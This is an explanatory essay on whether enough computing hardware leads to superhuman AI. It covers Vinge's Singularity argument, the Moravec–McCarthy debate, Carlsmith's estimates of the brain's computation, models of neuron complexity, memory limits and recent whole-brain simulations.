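# Does Sufficient Hardware Lead to Superhuman Intelligence? Brain Compute, Self-Aware Architectures and Scaling

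## What does the argument claim?

The argument from hardware, used in AI forecasting, holds that once computers have enough processing power, people will be able to build a self-aware mind on them, and that this mind will far exceed human intelligence. Enough processing power, or hardware sufficiency, means that available computers could run a human-level mind if the right software existed. Such a mind would be a superintelligence if it became far better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field, as the argument predicts.

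One of the best-known versions of the argument comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces that tie people so closely to computers that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. The first three depend on better computer hardware. Because hardware had improved steadily for decades, Vinge expected one of them to succeed within about thirty years.

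He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machine intelligence until hardware matched the brain. A weaker computer might achieve it very slowly, but he considered that far-fetched. He thought it more likely that the software would be tricky to devise and take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

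In Vinge's last inference, the surplus hardware arises because programmers fail for some years after the hardware is good enough, and the hardware keeps improving during that time. He does not say that a machine mind needs more hardware than a brain has.

### The five steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some finite amount of computer hardware can do what a human brain does.
2. Computers with that much power will exist.
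3. Someone will then produce the software for a self-aware general intelligence, a system able to learn and perform the wide range of intellectual tasks that humans can.
4. By that time computers will be far more powerful than the software needs.
5. The resulting intelligence will go far beyond the human level.

Vinge states steps 2 and 4 outright but accepts step 1 only conditionally. He describes a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer company, where participants generally agreed that minds can exist on non-biological hardware but disagreed widely about how much hardware would match a brain. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case those computers could fall short by a factor of as much as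 ten billion. Vinge grants that if this second group is right, the Singularity (his name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence) may never happen. He says the same would be true if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle, who both argued against the possibility of machine minds, is right.

Vinge leaves step 3 for the reader to supply. He explains that people will keep trying because automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would only let somebody else get there first, but their effort does not guarantee success. He gives no method for writing the software and no estimate of how hard it is. He imagines the breakthrough as a possible accident that surprises researchers who believed they were "just tweaking some parameters". A few years later, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), filled in more of this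 step by discussing ways to create the software, alongside estimates of the brain's processing power and of when computers will match it.

If step 3 is slow and hardware keeps growing steadily, step 4 follows. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) reported in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War and every eighteen months in the 1980s. These rates allow a rough estimate of the surplus. If programmers needed ten more years after hardware had caught up with the brain, they would have 32 times (2^5) the necessary power at the slower rate and about 100 times at the faster one. The surplus would be larger if the software were harder to find, because hardware would have more time to improve.

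But the surplus grows only while the hardware trend lasts, and Vinge doubted that the trend could last without progress in software. If nothing ever "wakes up", he expected hardware performance to level off because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. On his account, steps 2 and 4 therefore depend partly on the kind of success that step 3 assumes.

Vinge later sketched how step 3 might fail. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he suggested, half in jest, that Murphy's Law might trump Moore's Law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in chips. Under this rule, the greatest possible effectiveness of software (E) grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware (H), or E = k log₁₀ H. Every tenfold gain in hardware then adds the same amount, k, to E. A million-fold gain adds 6k, and exponential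 growth in hardware produces only linear progress in software. Such a law would damage step 5 as badly as step 3, since a large surplus of hardware would be of little use. Vinge offered no data for it, but he took the general worry seriously enough that, in a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, he made software's continued failure to keep pace with hardware the main cause of a future without a Singularity.

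### Measuring the hardware

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are claims about quantities. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measure the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measure the rate, in operations per second. A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 10^15 × 86,400 operations, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. People often confuse the two, partly because the abbreviations look alike and partly because "compute" can mean either. Moravec and other older authors used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which is also a rate.

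Producing a mind and running it require separate amounts of computation. Most current AI systems learn from data, which means a computer works through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program does well on them. The total computation this takes is the training compute. The finished program needs more computation each time someone uses it, and this is the inference compute. Moravec described the same division in 1998. He imagined big factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, that would process the training data and distil the results into efficient programs for the robots' smaller processors.

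"Enough hardware" can therefore mean enough to run a human-level mind at human speed or enough to produce one by training. The first is a rate, in FLOP/s, and is what estimates of the brain's computation naturally give. The second is a total, in FLOP, and can't be determined from the brain's speed alone. Vinge compares hardware with the brain without distinguishing the two meanings.

The surplus in step 4 is called hardware overhang. It means that far more hardware exists than a human-level program needs, so the hardware's owners can run the first such program fast or in many copies. Suppose, for illustration, that the program needs 10^15 FLOP/s to think at human speed and the largest computer supplies 10^18. The owner could run a thousand copies at once or, if the work divides well among many processors, a single copy at up to a thousand times human speed. Neither is yet superintelligence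 in the sense of step 5, which requires better thinking, not just more or faster thinking.

### Hardware or ideas?

Twelve years after his essay, Vinge (2005) noted in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* that practical software is impossible without the hardware, but asked what effect better hardware can have on software. Step 3 depends on the answer, which computer scientists had disagreed about since the field began.

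In 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, argued that the main obstacle to machine intelligence was software rather than hardware. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing favoured the low end and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits, about 125 megabytes, to do well at his imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. He also thought computers were fast enough, since their parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

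Turing regarded the programming as the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that pace might finish the roughly 10^9 digits in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. His storage figure was a hunch that he did not derive from anything known about the brain.

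The dispute became sharper in the 1970s, between Moravec and his adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) claimed that existing computers were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system, and that this gap explained the field's disappointing results. He complained that researchers were spending their effort on clever shortcuts without evidence that the shortcuts existed. He compared the problem to building aircraft, which is very hard with weak engines. With enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from. Moravec also thought more computing power would help researchers find the right software, because they could try competing schemes and use the results to improve them instead of waiting for a theory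 of intelligence.

McCarthy (1976) replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He flatly rejected Moravec's statement that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems.

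McCarthy's best point was that if computing power were the only thing missing, someone should already be able to demonstrate human-like vision in slow motion. By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe needed 160 seconds to apply one simple visual operation to a picture of a million points, and human vision combines about a thousand such operations. The PDP-10 should therefore be able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. McCarthy observed that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer machine would need only about nine hours.

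This is a strong objection, because a computer that is merely too slow can still do the job if given enough time. Moravec had partial answers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the machines also had far too little memory, and a computer without enough memory cannot do the job however long it runs. Research by trial and error is also much harder when each trial takes two days. But neither answer shows that anyone in 1976 knew which program to run.

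McCarthy also conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. On this reading, the two men were partly answering different questions. McCarthy was asking how little hardware a mind could run on if its programmers understood everything, while Moravec was asking how much hardware ordinary researchers need before they can find a working program. Vinge's forecast depends on the answer to Moravec's question, because step 3 of the forecast is a search full of false starts.

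Neither man changed his position much afterwards. According to Moravec, McCarthy used to joke that the missing theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of thirty years earlier, at the time of the original quarrel, had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". If a computer needed a great deal of calculation to match a person, he took that as a sign that its programmers did not understand how the task is done. Moravec, in *Ripples and Puddles*, granted that existing hardware could seem sufficient for reasoning but called the idea preposterous for sight and hearing, where megabytes of raw data arrive every second. A later forum post, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, takes McCarthy's side, arguing that more hardware will not bring existing algorithms to human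 level because a major insight is missing. Its author calls the view controversial and offers only gut instinct for a key part of it, that the brain's core learning method is short enough to fit into a handful of papers.

If McCarthy was right, hardware was sufficient by the 1970s and no human-level machine followed for decades, so the date at which computers match the brain is almost useless for predicting when such a machine will arrive. If Moravec was right, that date is about the best guide a forecaster has.

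### Where self-awareness comes in

Vinge gives two reasons to expect a human-level machine to lead to a superhuman one, and neither requires the machine to be self-aware. First, spare hardware could let a human-level mind at least think faster. Second, machines could design better machines. Vinge takes this idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

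Other passages in the essay also suggest that self-awareness is not what makes a mind superhuman. Closer human-computer interfaces and improved human biology would produce superhuman intelligence without an aware machine, and Vinge thinks that amplifying human intelligence is very likely an easier route than pure AI. He also pictures "self-aware daemons" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background) doing menial work inside larger minds. These programs are only human-equivalent, so awareness alone cannot make a mind superhuman. Elsewhere he imagines self-awareness that grows or shrinks to suit the problem, which makes it sound like another adjustable resource. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) defines the Singularity by creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", without mentioning awareness.

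However, he describes failure as a case where nothing wakes up and there is no intellectual runaway, so he seems to expect awareness and superhuman ability to appear together. He does not argue that one produces the other, and he never defines "awake" or "self-aware", which people use to mean at least four different things.

The simplest form of self-awareness is a self-model, a part of a system that represents the system's own states, abilities or actions. A robot arm that stores the lengths of its own segments and uses them to plan a reach has a self-model, though few people would say it has a mind. In engineering, a self-aware architecture is a design that includes a self-model and uses it in reasoning and control. Turing expected computers to do something like this in the near future, by helping to write their own programs and predicting the effects of changes to their own structure.

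Introspection requires more. A system introspects when its access to its internal states makes its reports about them accurate. Suppose a program reports 70 per cent confidence in an answer. If the number comes from some internal quantity that tracks its confidence, the program is introspecting. If the number comes from a record showing that such programs get 70 per cent of such questions right, the program is not introspecting, because anyone with that record could have given the same number.

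A system can also know facts about its situation, such as what kind of thing it is, who operates it, and whether its current task is a test. This is knowledge about the world that happens to concern the system itself. The system could learn all of it from documents without having any access to its own workings.

Phenomenal consciousness is the having of experience, such as the felt quality of pain or of seeing red. It is distinct from the ability to represent or report oneself, but the two are easily confused. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson refused to treat a machine as the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet out of felt emotion and also know that it had written it. A machine might meet the second demand, which concerns self-knowledge, without meeting the first, which concerns experience. Vinge's "awake" in step 3 could refer to either. Engineers can deliberately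 build a self-model and check whether it is accurate, but there is no agreed test for experience in a machine.

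## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Participants in Vinge's 1992 workshop disagreed by a factor of up to ten million about how far the computers of the time fell short of a brain. No measurement could settle the matter then or now, because a brain doesn't do arithmetic on decimal numbers and so has no FLOP to count. Researchers instead estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform every intellectual task that a brain can, given the right program.

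*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) is probably the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computation. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10 per cent likely that a computer would need more than 10^21. These numbers differ by a factor of a million, mostly because nobody knows how much of a nerve cell's inner workings a program would have to copy.

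### Scaling up from the retina

One way around that problem is to start with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose the retina, a paper-thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its roughly 100 million neurons process the incoming image and send the results onward through the optic nerve, a cable of a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image and indicates a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (motion). The retina gets through about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so:

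10^7 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimates that a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times as large as a retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by this ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small next to the other uncertainties.

This was Moravec's third estimate. He recalled in 2004 that in the 1970s he had compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, which gave about 10^12 operations a second. In the 1980s he did the retina calculation and scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. His figure for the retina stayed at a billion operations a second,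 so the last tenfold increase came entirely from scaling by volume rather than by neuron count.

Scaling by other measures widens the range of estimates. Carlsmith lists factors of 1,000 to 10,000 for neurons and 100,000 to a million for synapses, the junctions between neurons. Multiplying Moravec's billion by the full set of factors gives estimates from 10^12 to 10^15. The factor for volume is also uncertain because estimates of the retina's weight differ. Moravec used 0.02 grams, but the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, which would lower the factor to about 4,000 and Moravec's estimate from 10^14 to 4 × 10^12.

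The 10^14 figure also assumes very good software. It allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate the combined behavior of groups of a thousand neurons. Bostrom pointed out that unless engineers can build such modules without first building a whole brain, they will learn how to simplify the groups only after they have a human-level machine. The first such machine would then need the greater computing power required to simulate individual neurons.

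Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, checked his figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, when it calculated chess moves like a 3-million-MIPS computer, which is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible.

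The bigger problem is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash doesn't arrive, and adjust to different light levels. Carlsmith therefore looked at two newer projects that trained neural networks (programs built from layers of simple, loosely neuron-like units) to predict how the retina's output cells respond to natural images. One used salamander cells and the other primate cells. He roughly calculated that the networks use 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s for each output cell, whereas Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second. The networks' figures imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s when scaled up to a whole brain.

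He reasonably treats these higher figures as weak evidence, because it is unclear how the networks would scale to a million cells and their designers were not trying to make them small. The salamander network would need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the activity of 2,500 cells viewing a 50-by-50-pixel image. A network that sorts much larger colour images into a thousand categories, at ten images a second, needs about half as much. It would be odd if reproducing what a small patch of retina does really took more computation than recognising objects.

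Estimates scaled up from image recognition are far lower. According to Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes, has roughly 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex did nothing but sort pictures at 10^10 FLOP/s, the whole brain would need only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But it clearly does much more. In recordings from 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the picture on display explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons. If, for illustration, sorting pictures were 1 per cent of the region's work, the total would rise to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. Nobody knows the true share, and this is the main weakness of what Carlsmith calls the functional method.

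### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith puts more weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates how much arithmetic it takes to imitate the brain's parts. Neurons receive signals from one another at synapses. If the incoming signals push a neuron's voltage past a threshold, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down its output fibre to its synapses with other cells. Carlsmith reasons that processes inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a program that reproduces those signals could leave out most of the biology.

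The core of the method is a multiplication:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

His low estimate, 10^13 FLOP per second, assumes 10^14 synapses, an average of 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike. His high estimate, 10^17, assumes 10^15 synapses, 1 spike per second and 100 FLOP per spike. The 1 FLOP covers adding the synapse's strength, or weight, to the receiving neuron's voltage. The 100 FLOP also covers possible complications, such as the rise and fall of a spike's effect over about 20 milliseconds, for which Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP.

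The firing rate explains much of the difference from older estimates. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and arrived at about 10^17 operations a second. But the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that even an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, Bostrom's calculation gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second.

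The program must also work out when each neuron fires. This may take substantial computation even though the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because a simulation may have to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, whether or not it receives input. Carlsmith compares three levels of detail. The simplest unit in artificial networks takes about 1 FLOP per update, so updating 10^11 neurons every 10 milliseconds takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A compact model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the currents flowing through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this last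 level of detail unnecessary for matching what the brain can do.

He thinks the changes in synapses during learning fit into the same range, though he calls them one of his largest uncertainties. Neurons also communicate by slower means. Some release larger signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to whole groups of cells, but releasing one packet may take about 400 spikes. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons and probably process some information too, but one study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. These mechanisms can strongly affect how a brain behaves without adding much computation, because a program needs fewer updates to track a slow, widespread process.

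The weakest assumption in the calculation is that an idle synapse requires no computation. If the program had to update every synapse each millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update. Many brain simulations work this way. Carlsmith regards the wasted computation as an engineering problem rather than something the brain's abilities depend on. That seems right for a synapse with a fixed weight, but less obviously so if chemical changes continue inside the synapse between spikes.

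### How complicated is a single neuron?

All of this treats a neuron as something that adds up its inputs and fires, perhaps with a few refinements. But those inputs arrive on dendrites, branching extensions of the cell that can produce spikes of their own. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can also have a much larger effect than they would separately.

One argument suggests that processing in the dendrites adds little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each nonlinear step, such as checking whether a sum is large enough to have an effect, takes 10. Adding all the inputs and applying one nonlinear step then takes 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each sum 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more of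 these steps than it has inputs, so the total can grow at most about elevenfold. Carlsmith credits this argument to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. It works best if the program updates every input at every time step. If the program skips idle synapses but must still update every branch each millisecond, the branches could raise the total a hundredfold or more.

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure comes from a 2021 paper in *Neuron* by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They took a detailed computer model of a neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond from its inputs. According to Carlsmith, who worked from the 2020 preprint, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors, a single hidden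 layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty of predicting the spikes seems to come from these receptors.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the large network needs. For each millisecond of simulated time, its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps into 128 channels, which takes about 5.7 million multiply-and-add operations. The other six layers take about 3.4 million. Rounding the total up to ten million and counting each operation as two FLOP gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The latter figure is 20,000 times the top of his own range.

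The network's size is only an upper bound on what is needed to reproduce the neuron's behaviour, so it shouldn't be taken as the neuron's computing power. The researchers thought a smaller network might work. They were also trying to predict the exact timing of individual spikes, which the brain may not need in most places. And something can be hard to predict without computing anything useful. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. The result also gives some support for simplifying neuron models. Carlsmith estimates very loosely that running the original detailed model for every neuron would take about 10^24 FLOP/s, so the network reproduced that model's behaviour with about a thousandth of the computation.

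Other researchers have approximated neurons with simpler models. Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues (2003) explained 94 per cent of the variation in a detailed neuron model's firing with a two-layer network, against 82 per cent with a single layer. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted a model neuron's voltage with over 90 per cent accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying one nonlinear step. These results show that the computation needed to copy a neuron depends heavily on how exact the copy has to be. They don't refute the seven-layer result, because the studies used different neuron models, inputs and measures of success.

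Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing usefulness directly by teaching a living neuron to do something that supposedly requires a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the higher figure. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

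### From spikes to molecules

Another approach, called brain emulation, would be to copy a particular brain in software in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation this would require in their 2008 roadmap. Carlsmith reports that their estimates range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on what the emulation has to track.

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
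|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| The metabolome, the small molecules in a cell's chemistry | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Each estimate is the number of elements in the model multiplied by the FLOP each one takes per update and by the number of updates per second. A model of spikes can represent a synapse with a single number. A chemical model has to divide the cell into small compartments and follow many kinds of molecules in each one, with equations for how they react and drift between compartments. It also needs shorter time steps to capture fast reactions. If it followed 1,000 substances instead of that single number, in ten times as many places and with time steps a hundred times shorter, it would need a million times as many FLOP per second, even if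 the arithmetic for each substance stayed as simple as before. A model of individual molecules would have to track vastly more elements.

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected that an emulation would need a level of detail between spikes and the metabolome, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. They had chosen to attend a workshop on copying brains, which is a more demanding goal than matching a brain's abilities.

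Computers show how large that difference can be. The V100, an Nvidia chip of the late 2010s, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Carlsmith uses this example to argue that counting synapses and spikes could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. It could also underestimate it, since nobody has shown that a model at the level of spikes reproduces everything a brain can do.

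### What the brain's energy allows

Physics offers a ceiling that doesn't depend on choosing the right level of detail. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 K, this comes to:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

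A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Sandberg did a similar calculation in 2016 and got 1.6 × 10^22, using a heat per bit that looks too low for body temperature, but the difference hardly matters here.

Converting bits to FLOP requires the further assumption that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to do the same work. This assumption could be false, because a physical process can use very little energy and still take an enormous amount of arithmetic to simulate. Carlsmith does not consider the limit method airtight, partly for this reason, but he thinks it unlikely that the true requirement is above the ceiling, and several of his experts were quite confident that it is not. If they are right, the figures of 10^25 and above in the roadmap must include a great deal of arithmetic that has nothing to do with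 thinking. The seven-layer network, at 2 × 10^21, is just below the ceiling.

The real figure is probably far below the ceiling, because neurons are much less efficient than that. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for the information they handle. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives roughly 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits a second. This calculation is loose, since handling a bit of information is not the same as performing a FLOP, but the result falls within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 without any assumption about how neurons work.

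His fourth approach, the communication method, uses the rate at which signals cross connections in the brain, which the research group AI Impacts estimated at between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 a second. In a small sample of computers, the group found about 1.7 billion such crossings a second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform the equivalent of about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This assigns about 600 FLOP to each signal, a figure that reflects how engineers happened to balance computation and communication in those machines. Carlsmith did not vet the estimates, and there is no obvious reason why a brain should share the ratio.

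### Enough or necessary?

These methods can show at most that a certain number of FLOP/s is enough to do a brain's work, not the smallest number that would be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when there is only one existing bridge to study. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough for a new one, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

The estimates can therefore support the argument from hardware, but they can't show that hardware is insufficient. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough and computers have it, step 1 holds and hardware is sufficient. Computers with less might still be fast enough, because a well-understood program need not resemble a brain, so McCarthy's claim that the machines of the 1970s were already fast enough is compatible with every number given so far.

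The minimum may be lower than what the brain uses. The brain had to fit into a skull, run on 20 watts, be built from slow and noisy cells, and develop from a genome too small to specify each connection. Many neurons also seem to do the same job, perhaps because no single one is reliable. Christiano, however, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the minimum would be about as much computation as the brain performs. Carlsmith did not look into this claim. Overall, he found the arguments that his range is too high more convincing than the arguments that it is too low. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

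An amount of computation that is enough for the best possible program may be too little for the first one researchers find. The estimates don't measure how much more computation that first program would need.

### Memory and bandwidth

Besides FLOP/s, a computer needs enough memory to store a program's data and enough bandwidth, the rate at which data can move, to bring the data to the processors in time. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has plenty of both and warns that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling.

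Older forecasters worried less about memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, or 100 million megabytes. He estimated the brain's processing speed at 100 million MIPS, so this matched the ratio of about one megabyte per MIPS that computers had long offered. Bostrom concluded that speed would be the bottleneck for a neuron-level simulation, but he assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second. At 0.1 to 1 signals a second, storing a byte per synapse becomes at least as demanding as processing the signals.

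In 2020 a V100 performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. According to Nvidia, its B200 chip, announced in 2024, performs roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, which is more than Carlsmith's 10^15. But the chip has only about 180 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take about 550 chips, and 10^15 synapses would take ten times as many.

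Memory bandwidth is also a constraint. For each signal, the chip has to fetch at least the synapse's weight, which is one byte, and then performs perhaps one FLOP with it. A brain's 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second would therefore require at least as many bytes a second. A B200 can move about 8 × 10^12 bytes a second, so the upper figure would need about 125 chips, even though the arithmetic would use only half the capacity of one.

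A program that doesn't imitate synapses might need much less memory and fewer FLOP/s. For a brain-like program, though, the 550 chips needed for storage would provide about 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times Carlsmith's 10^15. This surplus wouldn't make the program think a thousand times faster, because the processors would spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

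## What happened when computers ran networks the size of a brain?

Supercomputers have been able to run networks with nearly as many neurons as a human brain since at least 2012. That year, an IBM program called Compass simulated 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, about 388 times slower than real time, according to a survey of earlier work in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Such runs are the closest thing to a direct test of hardware without the right software. They have the brain's parts in roughly the right numbers, but nobody has measured how those parts are connected in a human brain or how strong each connection is.

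Three recent projects went further. In 2025 Japan's University of Electro-Communications, the Allen Institute in Seattle and several partners simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Lu and colleagues ran a human-scale network on a Chinese cluster of GPUs, the graphics chips that now do most AI computing. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) described a network with about twice as many synapses as Lu's on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

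| | Mouse cortex | Lu and colleagues | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9 million | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 47.8 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Neuron model | Branching tree of many compartments | Single voltage with a firing threshold | Single voltage with a firing threshold |
| Hardware used | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | 14,012 GPUs | 18,432 nodes of LineShine |
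| Memory of that hardware | About 4.7 petabytes | 0.22 petabytes | About 10.6 petabytes |
| Slower than real time | About 32 times | 65 to 119 times | Not reported |

A node is one of the many separate computers that make up a supercomputer, and a petabyte is 10^15 bytes.

### A mouse cortex at rest

The mouse simulation is by far the smallest and most detailed of the three. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) calls the simulated neurons "biophysical". The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains that the program calculates ion flows and voltages in many compartments along each cell's branches. The simulation can therefore include the processing in dendrites that simpler models leave out.

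Simulating this much detail takes a lot of computing. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the run, and each simulated second took about 32 seconds to compute, according to a blog post by Liarokapis (2025), *Simulation of How Brain Works*. If both figures describe the same run, real-time speed would take about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 2.6 × 10^10 for each neuron. That is close to the 2 × 10^10 that Carlsmith calculated for the seven-layer network that imitates one neuron. Scaled up by number of neurons, a human brain simulation of the same kind would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. These figures are for one program at one level of detail, and are little guide to how much of that detail a mind needs.

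The simulated cortex was in a resting state, with no body and no task. It also lacked the rest of the brain, which contains most of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's researchers, said in GEN's *Brain simulation* that the work was "only the first step" towards whole-brain models.

### Two human-sized networks

Lu and colleagues used far simpler neurons. Each has a single voltage, which leaks back towards its resting level between incoming signals and resets after a spike. They divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across and used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each cube contains and how likely any two cubes are to be connected. They then chose at random which individual neurons to connect. Neurons received an average of 1,000 connections in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum.

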